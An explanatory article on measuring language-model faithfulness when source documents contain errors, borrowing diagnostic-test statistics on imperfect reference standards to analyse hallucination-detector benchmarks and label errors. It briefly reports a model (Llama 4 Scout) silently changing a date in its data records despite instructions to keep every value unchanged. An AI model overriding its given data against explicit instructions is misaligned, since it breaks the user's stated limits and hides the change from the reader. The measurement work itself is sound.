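# Measuring model faithfulness when the reference documents themselves contain mistakes

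## What is being measured, and what counts as a flawed standard?

Faithfulness, in the evaluation of language models, is agreement between what a model writes and the document it is working from. Researchers measure it in tasks such as summarising news articles, answering questions from retrieved documents, and turning database records into prose. The usual method is to split the output into statements, compare each one with the document, and count those that the document does not support. Real documents contain mistakes, though, so a false statement in the output can arise either because the model misreported the document or because it correctly reported a document that was wrong. Medical researchers often face a similar problem when they assess a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an older test that makes errors of its own.

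*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to summarise a student's work, in which the student calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The model's summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period (roughly the eighth to the fifth century BC). This is true, but it makes the summary a bad one, because a teacher who reads it will conclude that the student knows who Confucius was.

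### Faithful and accurate are different properties

The *source* is the document or documents that a user gives a model to work from, which here is the student's text. A *claim* is a single checkable statement in the model's output. A claim is *faithful* if the source supports it, even if the source is wrong. It is *factually accurate* if it is true of the world. A claim can therefore be both faithful and accurate, only faithful, only accurate, or neither.

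| | Faithful: the source supports the claim | Unfaithful: the source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True of the world** | Faithful and accurate: "Confucius was a philosopher" | Silent correction: "Confucius was a Chinese philosopher" |
| **False of the world** | Inherited error: "Confucius was a US philosopher" | New error: "Confucius was a French philosopher" |

In their survey of evaluation methods, *Can We Catch the Elephant?*, Qi, He and Yuan (2024) call the two axes *source faithfulness* and *world factuality*. They illustrate all four combinations with a short article about Taylor Swift that misstates the title of her album *1989* as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful to the article but false, while one that gives the title as "1989" is true but unfaithful. A summary that omits the title avoids both problems. One that places her boyfriend, Travis Kelce,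 on his old college football team is false and also unfaithful, since the article never mentions that team.

Silent corrections also occur when the instructions forbid them. In one experiment from *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), Llama 4 Scout had to write text using only a set of data records and keep every value unchanged. The records dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but the model wrote 1620, the correct year.

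The true-but-unfaithful cell also includes true additions, which are accurate facts that the source doesn't contain. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a summary that dates a London mayoral election to 2016 when the article gives no year. The article had no error for the model to correct. The model added the year from its *stored knowledge*, meaning what it learned in training.

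Results depend heavily on how an evaluator divides the output into claims. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) points out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" should be treated as different claims. Attribution needs the same care. "Confucius was a US philosopher" is false, but "the student writes that Confucius was a US philosopher" is both true and faithful. One can argue that every sentence of a summary implicitly begins with "the source states that", in which case an inherited error isn't an error. That seems right for a teacher reading a summary of homework, but much less so for someone who asks a search assistant a medical question and gets the contents of a mistaken web page as plain fact. Whether inherited errors matter therefore depends on what the reader will do with the output, and evaluators have to settle this before they count errors.

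Not every published grid has these four cells. Li and colleagues cross the truth of the *source* with the truth of the output. Their grid puts "US philosopher" and "French philosopher" in the same cell, as false output from a false source, although the model copied one and invented the other. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that its news articles are correct, so no summary can be both faithful and false, and the inherited-error cell is empty. That simplification is reasonable for a benchmark made from edited news, but it means that the scores don't measure how a system handles a bad source.

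### Where a flagged correction goes

A model can also report what the source contains and add that it appears to be wrong, as in "The student calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period; in fact he was Chinese and lived more than 2,300 years earlier." This *flagged correction* doesn't fit the table well because it contains a faithful claim and an unfaithful one, both true. The reader learns what the student wrote and who Confucius was. A strict claim-by-claim count still records the unfaithful claim as a failure, though it may be the most useful claim in the summary.

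Existing schemes handle this case differently. Li and colleagues sort outputs by whether they contain the wrong name that was planted, the correct original name, both, or neither. A flagged correction falls under "both", but so does a summary that wrongly puts two actors in the same film. In their example of a correction, the source wrongly calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, and the model's sentence begins "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro", so the reader has to guess what the source contained.

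*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses eight categories and makes a finer distinction. It accepts a faithful summary followed by a separate disclaimer, but fails a summary that is interrupted by a "however" and a correction, or that inserts words such as "falsely" or "debunked" into its account of the source. The reasoning is that a summariser should preserve the strength of the original statement. This is defensible, but a reader might learn much the same thing from all three versions. Different criteria would give a different faithfulness rate for the same outputs. The safest course is to count flagged corrections separately and publish the number, so that readers can decide whether to treat them as faithful.

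### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Older work mostly uses the word *hallucination* and divides it into intrinsic and extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document and extrinsic if it adds material from outside it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the two by their logical relation to the source: intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it.

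The two definitions usually agree, but they classify silent corrections differently. The word "Chinese" appears nowhere in the student's text, so the correction looks extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition. It also contradicts the text, so it is intrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition, and Li and colleagues classify it that way too. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) later reserved "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's *training data*, so a true addition that the model learned in training no longer qualifies. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that 95% of faithfulness errors in book-length summaries were extrinsic, but the figure means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

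Maynez and Ji define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations as two kinds of unfaithful output, the right-hand column of the table. An inherited error is neither, because the source supports it. The terms also don't separate true claims from false ones. Treating "unfaithful" as a stand-in for "false" did limited damage in 2020, when Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were also false. It is less reliable for models with more stored knowledge, because they have more true claims to put in place of what the source contains.

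### How medicine measures a test

Diagnostic research has separate terms for these things. The *index test* is the test whose accuracy researchers want to know. The *target condition* is what the test is meant to detect, such as an infection. The *reference standard* is the method whose results researchers treat as true for the study. In an invented example, 1,000 people take a new test and the reference standard is perfect.

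| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Test negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test passes, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. *Prevalence* is the true share of people who have the condition, here 10%. The test flags 13.5% of everyone tested, so counting the positives from even a fairly good test does not give the prevalence.

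The column headings come from the reference standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles on what to do without a perfect standard, defines a *gold standard* as one whose sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. Few real standards meet that definition. According to *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, most diagnostic studies cannot establish the target condition with certainty, and such studies can only show how well the index test and the reference standard agree. If the standard puts some infected people in the "not infected" column, a test that correctly flags them has those results counted as false positives. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call this distortion *reference standard bias*.

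### Two ways to map the terms onto models

In model evaluation, the index test is usually a *judge*, a language model or other program that scores another model's output. The cases are claims instead of patients. The meanings of the other terms depend on what the judge is supposed to detect.

| | Target condition: the claim is false | Target condition: the claim is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| What settles the true state | The world | The source |
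| Reference standard in practice | The source, used as a guide to the world | A human label, or a judge that researchers trust in its place |
| How the standard errs | The source is wrong, or lacks something true | The annotator or judge misreads, skims, or relies on outside knowledge |
| Prevalence | Share of claims that are false | Share of claims that are unfaithful |

An evaluator who marks a claim false whenever it departs from the source is using the source as an imperfect reference standard. On the student's text, the evaluator would wrongly pass "US philosopher" and wrongly flag "Chinese philosopher". A judge with some knowledge of history would get both claims right but score zero on them when graded against the source.

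If the target condition is unfaithfulness, factual errors in the source do not make it a flawed standard, because the evaluator wants to know whether the output matches what the source contains. Liu and colleagues make this explicit by asking every evaluation to name its reference world and its *conflict policy*, a rule for which information takes precedence when two pieces disagree. For summarisation, they give the source precedence over all outside knowledge. They imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count this answer as a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not. Neither would be mistaken about Holmes, and they would disagree only because they apply different conflict policies.

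Errors can still enter when someone reads the source and labels the claim. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes human evaluation as both "the gold standard" for faithfulness and "prone to subjective variation", but the medical definition of a gold standard doesn't allow for such variation. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked at four benchmarks in which people had labelled whole summaries as faithful or not. Five judge models unanimously flagged at least one sentence in 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries that people had passed on the respective benchmarks. An annotator then reread a sample of the flagged sentences against the sources and confirmed 61 of 78 as unfaithful. This shows that the human labels contain real errors, but it doesn't give an error rate for human labels in general, because the sample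 includes only sentences that all five judges flagged and the check is itself a human reading. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people pass a summary when most of it is supported, although the official rule fails a summary for a single unsupported sentence.

Most of the trouble in this subject comes from confusing the two columns, truth and faithfulness. Inconsistent terminology makes this easy to do. Ji and colleagues note that some researchers measure "factuality" against world knowledge, while others measure it against the source, which makes it the same as faithfulness. The confusion does no harm when a claim is both faithful and true, or when the model introduces a new error, which is both unfaithful and false. But the two measures disagree on inherited errors, which are faithful but false, and on silent corrections, which are true but unfaithful. For example, a judge that passes "Chinese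 philosopher" is right if it is meant to catch falsehoods, but wrong if it is meant to catch unfaithfulness.

Papers can seem to contradict each other for this reason. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a model corrects a false statement, while Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, fault a model for going along with one. The situations differ, since Chen and colleagues put the falsehood in the user's request rather than in a document to be summarized, but a model trained to do well on either measure could easily do worse on the other.

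Falsehood and unfaithfulness also require different remedies. Fact-checking the source helps researchers count false claims, but it does nothing for those counting unfaithful claims, who need more careful labels. The choice of measurement also affects the statistical corrections used in medicine, many of which require the sensitivity and specificity of the reference standard. A researcher who measures unfaithfulness and enters the source's error rate is correcting for errors that did not affect the measurement, while one who measures falsehood and enters only the annotators' error rate leaves all errors inherited from the source uncorrected.

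## What happens to a test's measured accuracy when the reference standard is wrong?

Developers usually validate a hallucination detector by running it on claims that people have marked as faithful or unfaithful. The sensitivity and specificity they report therefore measure the detector's agreement with the annotators. If the annotators make mistakes, a good detector can look poor, and a poor one can look good if it makes the same mistakes.

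### When the errors are independent

The simplest case is conditional independence, where the detector is equally likely to miss an unfaithful claim whether or not the annotators missed it, and equally likely to flag a faithful claim whether or not they flagged it. Here $p$ is the prevalence of unfaithful claims, $Se$ and $Sp$ are sensitivity and specificity, and the subscripts $T$ and $R$ denote the test (the detector) and the reference (the labels).

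A claim can receive the label "unfaithful" in two ways. Either it is unfaithful and the annotators caught it, which accounts for a share $p\,Se_R$ of all claims, or it is faithful and they flagged it by mistake, which accounts for $(1-p)(1-Sp_R)$. The detector flags a fraction $Se_T$ of the former but only $1-Sp_T$ of the latter. The sensitivity that the developer measures is therefore

$$Se_{app}=\frac{p\,Se_T\,Se_R+(1-p)(1-Sp_T)(1-Sp_R)}{p\,Se_R+(1-p)(1-Sp_R)}$$

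The same reasoning about claims with the label "faithful" gives

$$Sp_{app}=\frac{p\,(1-Se_T)(1-Se_R)+(1-p)\,Sp_T\,Sp_R}{p\,(1-Se_R)+(1-p)\,Sp_R}$$

Suppose the detector and the annotators each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 10% of claims are unfaithful. The results for 20,000 claims are below, where the first number in each sum counts claims that really are unfaithful.

| | Label: unfaithful | Label: faithful | Total |
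|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 1,620 + 45 = 1,665 | 180 + 855 = 1,035 | 2,700 |
| Detector passes | 180 + 855 = 1,035 | 20 + 16,245 = 16,265 | 17,300 |
| Total | 2,700 | 17,300 | 20,000 |

The detector's sensitivity appears to be 62% (1,665 of 2,700) instead of 90%, and its specificity 94% (16,265 of 17,300) instead of 95%. Sensitivity drops so much because 900 of the 2,700 "unfaithful" labels are wrong, so even a perfect detector would have a measured sensitivity of only 67%.

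Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive the size of the loss. Measured sensitivity falls by the share of "unfaithful" labels that are wrong, multiplied by Youden's index, $Se_T+Sp_T-1$, which is zero for a useless test and one for a perfect test. Here that is one third times 0.85, or 28 percentage points. Measured specificity falls by the share of "faithful" labels that are wrong, 1.2%, times 0.85, or 1 point. If the detector is better than chance, independent errors never make it look better than it is on either measure. Measured sensitivity is correct only if the annotators never flag a faithful claim, and measured specificity only if they never miss an unfaithful one.

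This kind of error once led researchers to discard a useful medical test. In a study of 320 Thai patients with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection, an antibody test called ELISA appeared to have a specificity of 73% when judged against bacterial culture, the usual standard. In *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013) used a latent class model, which does not assume that any one test is correct. They estimated that culture finds only about 62% of cases and that the ELISA's true specificity is about 95%. Many of its apparent false positives were infections that culture had missed. With the values from one of their fits (prevalence 55.4%, culture sensitivity 67.1% and specificity 100%, ELISA sensitivity 81.9% and specificity 95.2%), the formula above gives an apparent ELISA specificity of 72.8%.

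### The loss depends on prevalence

Researchers often prefer sensitivity and specificity to other measures because neither depends on how common the target condition is. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that this independence holds only with a perfect reference. In the table, the detector and annotators stay the same, and only the share of unfaithful claims changes.

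| Prevalence | Apparent sensitivity (true value 90%) | Apparent specificity (true value 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 46.4% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 61.7% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 80.2% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 53.6% |

At 1% prevalence, the annotators' false alarms outnumber the unfaithful claims they catch by more than five to one, so most of the detector's apparent misses are faithful claims that the annotators wrongly flagged. At high prevalence, the annotators' errors mainly distort measured specificity instead. This matters because benchmark designers often balance the two classes. The detector in the table would have a measured sensitivity of 86% on a balanced benchmark and 62% on ordinary output in which 10% of claims are unfaithful. A developer could easily conclude that it generalises badly, although neither the detector nor the annotators had changed.

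### When test and reference make the same mistakes

Real tests often fail on the same cases. Subtil and colleagues give the examples of tests with a similar biological basis and tests that detect severe disease more easily than mild disease. Similarly, a detector and an annotator might both catch an invented name but miss a slightly overstated conclusion.

Shared errors add a term to each formula. Let $\xi$ be the covariance of the two results among unfaithful claims, meaning how much more often both flag a claim than independence would predict, and let $\varepsilon$ be the same quantity among faithful claims. Then $C=p\,\xi+(1-p)\,\varepsilon$ is the extra agreement. Apparent sensitivity rises by $C$ divided by the share of claims with the label "unfaithful", and apparent specificity by $C$ divided by the share with the label "faithful". In the running example, at 10% prevalence, this gives:

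| Correlation between the two results | Apparent sensitivity (true value 90%) | Apparent specificity (true value 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.7% | 94.0% |
| 0.25 | 71.3% | 95.5% |
| 0.5 | 80.8% | 97.0% |
| 0.75 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the detector copies the labels, mistakes included, and gets a perfect score. Independent errors lower both measures and shared errors raise them, so a measure is overstated once the second effect is larger than the first. The correlation at which this happens can differ between the two measures. Here specificity is too high from a correlation of about 0.16, but sensitivity remains too low until about 0.74. Negative correlation, where the two tests tend to miss different cases, lowers both measures more than independent errors do.

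Cervical cancer screening shows how a flawed reference standard can inflate a test's measured sensitivity. In visual inspection, a health worker applies dilute acetic acid to the cervix and looks for white patches with the naked eye. The usual reference is colposcopy, in which a clinician looks through a magnifying instrument and biopsies whatever seems abnormal. Both methods miss small lesions. *Inappropriate gold standard bias in cervical cancer screening studies* (Pretorius, Bao and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 375 Chinese women with precancerous lesions or worse. Clinicians had also taken random biopsies from areas that looked normal, and a sample from the cervical canal. Visual inspection had a sensitivity of 65.9% against colposcopy-directed biopsy alone, but 45.9% against the full set of biopsies. The sensitivities of the other screening tests did not change.

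Every case that directed biopsy finds also counts as a case under the fuller standard, so directed biopsy has no false positives relative to that standard. According to the formula, it would therefore have measured the test's sensitivity correctly if its errors had been independent of the test's. The whole 20-point difference arises because the two tend to miss the same cases.

Two later studies found the same pattern. Cagle, Hu and colleagues (2009), in *Use of an expanded gold standard to estimate the accuracy of colposcopy*, screened 1,839 women. When they added the extra biopsies, the sensitivity of visual inspection fell from 69.5% to 58.4%, while specificity stayed at about 89%. In Zambia, Taghavi, Moono and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of screening tests for cervical precancer in women living with HIV*, recalculated their results as if clinicians had biopsied only visible lesions.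 The sensitivity of visual inspection rose from 22.8% to 44.9%, and that of a portable colposcope from 51.5% to 93.9%. The sensitivity of a molecular test for the virus that causes the disease also rose, from 67.3% to 85.7%, which complicates the explanation because that test doesn't involve looking for lesions. Perhaps lesions large enough to see are easier for any test to detect.

A reference that doesn't share the test's weaknesses can still be inaccurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, distinguishes a reference's independence from its accuracy. An expert who labels the same X-ray that the model reads can't see disease that the X-ray doesn't show. A CT scan is independent of the X-ray, but its sensitivity against tissue samples is only 0.89 to 0.91. The review accepts same-image labels when the target is a visible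 feature of the image rather than the disease. Faithfulness resembles that case because it is defined by the source and the claim, so annotators have to read the same texts as the detector and may find the same passages difficult.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the reference's sensitivity and specificity are known and the errors are independent, an evaluator can run the formulas backwards. Let $N$ be the number of claims, $e$ the number with the label "unfaithful", $g$ the number that the detector flags, and $a$ the number in both groups. The correction that Staquet and colleagues published in 1981 is equivalent to

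$$Se_T=\frac{a-g(1-Sp_R)}{e-N(1-Sp_R)}$$

For specificity, let $f$ be the number with the label "faithful", $h$ the number that the detector passes, and $d$ the number in both groups:

$$Sp_T=\frac{d-h(1-Se_R)}{f-N(1-Se_R)}$$

In the worked example, sensitivity comes to (1,665 − 135) / (2,700 − 1,000) = 90% and specificity to (16,265 − 1,730) / (17,300 − 2,000) = 95%, which are the test's true values.

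Gart and Buck had published a correction in 1966 that starts from the apparent sensitivity and specificity instead of the counts. With $q=e/N$ for the share of claims with the label "unfaithful", it simplifies to

$$Se_T=\frac{Sp_R\,q\,Se_{app}-(1-Sp_R)(1-q)(1-Sp_{app})}{q-(1-Sp_R)}$$

$$Sp_T=\frac{Se_R\,(1-q)\,Sp_{app}-(1-Se_R)\,q\,(1-Se_{app})}{Se_R-q}$$

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two corrections always give the same answer. It then compares the method of Staquet and colleagues with one attributed to Brenner (1996), using simulated studies of 50 to 1,000 patients. When the tests' errors were independent and prevalence was 30%, the Staquet correction recovered the true values, although the paper recommends more than 200 patients when the index test is better than the reference.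 The Brenner correction did worse than no correction.

That last result probably reflects a misreading. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, argues that Brenner's equations calculate the apparent values from the true ones, and that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues used them to do the reverse. The algebra supports Sherwin, because the sensitivity equation they attribute to Brenner is the formula for $Se_{app}$ above, with measured values in place of true ones. Using it as a correction in the worked example lowers the measured sensitivity from 62% to 47%, which applies the same distortion a second time. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the Staquet correction but not about Brenner's work.

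The Staquet correction can make a large difference on real data. In one dataset that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed, a cell test for precancer had an apparent sensitivity of 65% and specificity of 89% against punch biopsy. Earlier research had estimated the biopsy's sensitivity at 74% and specificity at 91%. Correcting for the biopsy's errors raised the test's estimated sensitivity to 89% and specificity to 96%.

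The method becomes unreliable when prevalence is below about 10% or above about 90%, where it can give values below 0% or above 100%. In the simulations, the average corrected sensitivity was in the trillions at prevalences of 1% and 2%. In a real study of tooth decay with an estimated prevalence of 6%, the corrected sensitivity of a fluorescence camera was 109%. These errors occur because the denominator is the number of "unfaithful" labels minus the expected number of false labels. When unfaithful claims are rare, the two numbers are nearly equal, so a little sampling noise can make the result enormous or negative.

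Small errors in the assumed rates cause similar problems. In the worked example, the labels' true specificity is 95%. An evaluator who assumes 96% gets a corrected sensitivity of 82%, and one who assumes 94% gets just over 100%. Sherwin's own illustration, with 110 patients and a moderate prevalence, has the same weakness. Sherwin tries two sets of error rates for the reference and reports a specificity of 100% under one of them, but the formula gives 101.5%.

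Shared errors are worse, because the formula treats all the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that both methods performed poorly in every scenario with correlated errors, unless the covariance was close to zero. In the worked example, a correlation of only 0.25 produces a corrected sensitivity of 105%. At 0.5 it is 120%, much further from the true 90% than the uncorrected 81%. An impossible result can be a sign of shared errors, but independent errors can also produce one. *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2007) therefore recommends correction only where there is reliable information on both the reference's error rates and the correlation between its errors and the test's.

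Reporting a range of accuracy values instead of a single one partly addresses the problem. In their 2019 review, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a method by Emerson and colleagues that gives upper and lower bounds. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a 2026 validation of a program that reads head scans for signs of stroke, uses another approach. The researchers drew 50,000 plausible pairs of values for the reference's sensitivity and specificity, applied the correction to each, discarded the pairs that implied negative counts, and reported how many were left. This accounts for uncertainty in the reference's error rates, but it still assumes that the test's errors are independent of the reference's.

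### Human labels for hallucination detectors

To correct a detector's score, an evaluator needs the sensitivity and specificity of the human labels. Recent studies show that the labels contain many errors, but mostly don't report these two figures. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes annotators who, after two rounds of training, were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. If a set of labels had a sensitivity and specificity of 89%, and 10% of claims were unfaithful, a perfect detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 47%. The benchmark's final labels come from majority votes and may be more accurate than this.

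The effect also depends on which mistakes annotators make. Missed unfaithful claims lower a detector's apparent specificity, while faithful claims wrongly marked as unfaithful lower its apparent sensitivity. There is evidence of both kinds of mistake. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines a re-annotation of RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model outputs in which people marked the unsupported passages. The new annotations differ in 1,546 cases. In 676 of these, the original annotators marked nothing and the new version marks at least one passage. Overstated generalisations account for 39% of the 3,540 added passages, and numerical or logical slips for 25%. Under the original annotations, a detector that flagged these errors would have been scored as raising false alarms.

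Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found mostly the opposite mistake. They took 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, used language models to pick out suspicious labels, and read 344 of the examples themselves. The annotators' initial agreement on those 344 was only 52.4%. They judged 117 to be mislabelled (6.7% of the total) and 159 to be ambiguous (9.1%). In the part drawn from AggreFact-CNN, a collection of news summaries, their review cut the number of "unsupported" labels from 47 to 21. At most 12 of those became ambiguous, so at least 14 were wrong. An error rate from one benchmark therefore can't safely be used to correct scores on another.

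Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of detectors as well as their scores. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, rose from 73.4 to 81.2 on a measure that combines performance on both classes, but fell from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 and moved from third to second. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference often does little harm to the measured difference between two tests, but biases it strongly when one test shares the reference's errors and the other doesn't. MiniCheck may have shared more mistakes with the original annotators, or o1 may share mistakes with the language models that chose which labels to recheck. Seo and colleagues excluded those models from the ranking, but similar models could still benefit. Their results don't show which explanation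 is right.

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence of shared errors in their work on people's tendency to pass mostly supported summaries. They combined the same sentence-level verdicts into a summary score in two ways. On HaluEval, one of their benchmarks, scores from the model Qwen3-32B correlated with the human labels at 0.47 when they averaged the sentence verdicts, and at 0.39 when they used only the worst verdict, as the official rule requires. Noise in the verdicts hurts the strict method more, but they checked that the model's error rate was too low to explain the difference. A developer who chose the method that agreed better with the labels would therefore choose the one that breaks the rule in the same way as the annotators.

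Some labels are inconsistent because the rule for what counts as faithful is unclear. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected six green jackets. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times, which follows only if the reader knows that the winner receives a green jacket. Ding and colleagues put about 8% of 2,044 summary sentences in this category, and labeled about 14% plainly unfaithful. Suppose a detector flags all of the 14% and none of the 8%. Its sensitivity is 100% if the labels treat outside knowledge as acceptable, but 64% if they don't. Correcting for annotator error can't show which figure is right, because the annotators may have applied their own rule perfectly.

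Ding and colleagues also assume that the source never contradicts what is known about the world, and their definitions fail without this assumption. They classify a sentence as dependent on outside knowledge if it follows from the source and world knowledge together. In standard logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so if a mistake in the source contradicts world knowledge, even a made-up sentence would meet that definition.

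## What bias follows when source errors and model errors are counted together?

An evaluator can label every claim correctly and still measure the wrong thing. They might fact-check a model's output and report the share of false claims as its rate of unfaithfulness, or compare the output with the source and report the share of supported claims as its accuracy. Both methods work if the source has no mistakes and the model adds nothing from memory. Otherwise, the size of the measurement error depends on what the model does with the source's mistakes.

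### Deriving the bias

New errors count equally toward the false-claim rate $F$ and the unfaithfulness rate $U$, while claims that are faithful and true count toward neither. So $F - U$ equals the share of claims that are inherited errors minus the share that are true but unfaithful.

Both shares depend on how often the source is wrong. Let $e$ be the share of the model's claims that rest on a source error. Of these, the model copies a share $f$, silently corrects a share $c$ and replaces a share $n$ with a new error, so that $f+c+n=1$. The remaining claims concern things that the source gets right. Let $u$ be the share of them that are unfaithful and false, and $a$ the share that are true additions. Then

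$$U=e(c+n)+(1-e)(u+a)$$

$$F=e(f+n)+(1-e)u$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$F-U=e(f-c)-(1-e)a$$

The terms $n$ and $u$ cancel, so misreadings of the source don't add to the bias, however frequent they are. The false-claim rate overstates a model's unfaithfulness if the source errors it copies outnumber its corrections and true additions combined.

True additions affect the measured error rate even when the source is correct. Qi and colleagues built a news benchmark on the assumption that its articles are correct. One of its summaries describes Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom", which the article doesn't mention. Roughly a third of the summaries contain a true addition like this, a third contain a false one, and a third contain neither. A fact-checker would fault about one summary in three, while someone checking for faithfulness would fault about two in three.

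The derivation assumes that the evaluator labels every claim correctly and can tell which claims rest on a source error, including claims inferred from one. For example, if the source gives the wrong birth year and the model calculates an age from it, the age is also an inherited error. The derivation also assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself, since one passage could otherwise support a claim that another refutes. It leaves out corrections that the model flags, because a claim-by-claim count would treat them the same as unflagged ones.

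$e$ is a share of the claims in the output, not of the statements in the source. Leaving out a doubtful passage lowers a model's $e$, so two models that read the same documents can have different values.

Without true additions, the bias can't exceed $e$ in either direction, because $f-c$ lies between −1 and 1. For two models with the same $e$, switching measures can change the gap between them by at most $2e$. If a sample of fact-checked sources suggests that 2% of claims rest on source errors, the gap can change by at most four points, so a model that leads by five points on one measure will still lead on the other.

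The two measures can differ on individual claims even when the bias is zero. If a model copies half of the source errors and corrects the other half, $F$ equals $U$, but the measures differ on each of those claims.

### Two hypothetical models

Suppose two models each make 1,000 claims, 100 of which rest on errors in the source ($e=10\%$). Assume neither model adds true information that is missing from the source, so every unfaithful claim about the correct parts of the source is also false.

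| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, of 900 claims where the source is right | 27 | 45 |
| Source errors copied, of 100 | 95 | 30 |
| Source errors silently corrected | 2 | 65 |
| Source errors replaced by a new error | 3 | 5 |
| All unfaithful claims | 27 + 2 + 3 = 32 (3.2%) | 45 + 65 + 5 = 115 (11.5%) |
| All false claims | 27 + 95 + 3 = 125 (12.5%) | 45 + 30 + 5 = 80 (8.0%) |

The formula gives a bias of 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.02), or +9.3 percentage points, for model A, and 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.65), or −3.5 points, for model B. Model A makes less than a third as many unfaithful claims as model B but more than 1.5 times as many false ones, so counting false claims instead of unfaithful ones reverses their ranking.

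The reversal can also happen with a more accurate source. If each model's behavior stays the same and only $e$ changes, model B has the lower false-claim rate whenever more than about 3.1% of claims rest on source errors. Below that, model A is better on both measures. True additions would widen the gap between B's two rates. If 18 of B's 45 unfaithful claims about sound material were true, $a$ would be 2% and B's false-claim rate would drop to 6.2%, while its unfaithfulness would stay at 11.5%.

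### When agreement with the source is reported as truth

An evaluator who makes the opposite mistake would report accuracies of 96.8% for model A and 88.5% for model B, when the true figures are 87.5% and 92.0%. The bias is the same size as before, but it now favors the model that copies the source.

This evaluator uses the source as a reference standard for truth, but the accuracy of that standard depends on which model is being checked. On model A's output, checking against the source catches 30 of the 125 false claims, a sensitivity of 24%, and passes 873 of the 875 true ones, a specificity of 99.8%. On model B's output, the same check has a sensitivity of 62.5% (50 of 80) and a specificity of 92.9% (855 of 920). The source contains the same errors in both cases, but the accuracy differs because a copied error always passes the check and model A copies more of them.

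The reference standard's sensitivity and specificity differ here between models, although corrections for an imperfect standard usually assume that they stay the same. An evaluator who measured both on model A's output and used them to correct model B's score would conclude that 47% of model B's claims were false, when the real figure is 8%.

The field's vocabulary encourages this confusion. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software and runs a public hallucination leaderboard, says the leaderboard assesses how prone models are to "generate factually incorrect information". In the documentation for HHEM, the program that scores the summaries, Vectara instead defines text as hallucinated if the given evidence does not support it. In the example there, the source gives Berlin as the capital of France. Vectara classes the answer "Paris" as "factual but hallucinated" and calls this a common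 type of hallucination in retrieval systems.

That classification is correct if the goal is to detect unfaithfulness, but it becomes dangerous when someone treats the results as falsehoods to fix. Vectara also offers a tool that rewrites "inaccurate" output to match the context. In the France example, such a rewrite would replace a true statement with a false one.

### Choosing a model

Model A suits a lawyer who needs to know what a contract or witness statement contains, while model B may suit someone who only wants a true answer. But model B's silent corrections make its citations misleading, because a reader who follows the link for "Paris" will find a page that gives Berlin.

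Which model is better also depends on the quality of the documents. A developer who tests the two models on carefully edited articles will prefer model A on either measure. If the developer then runs model A on a collection where one claim in ten rests on a mistake, users will receive more false claims than they would from model B. The test was accurate, but only for an $e$ close to zero.

### Training on the wrong reward

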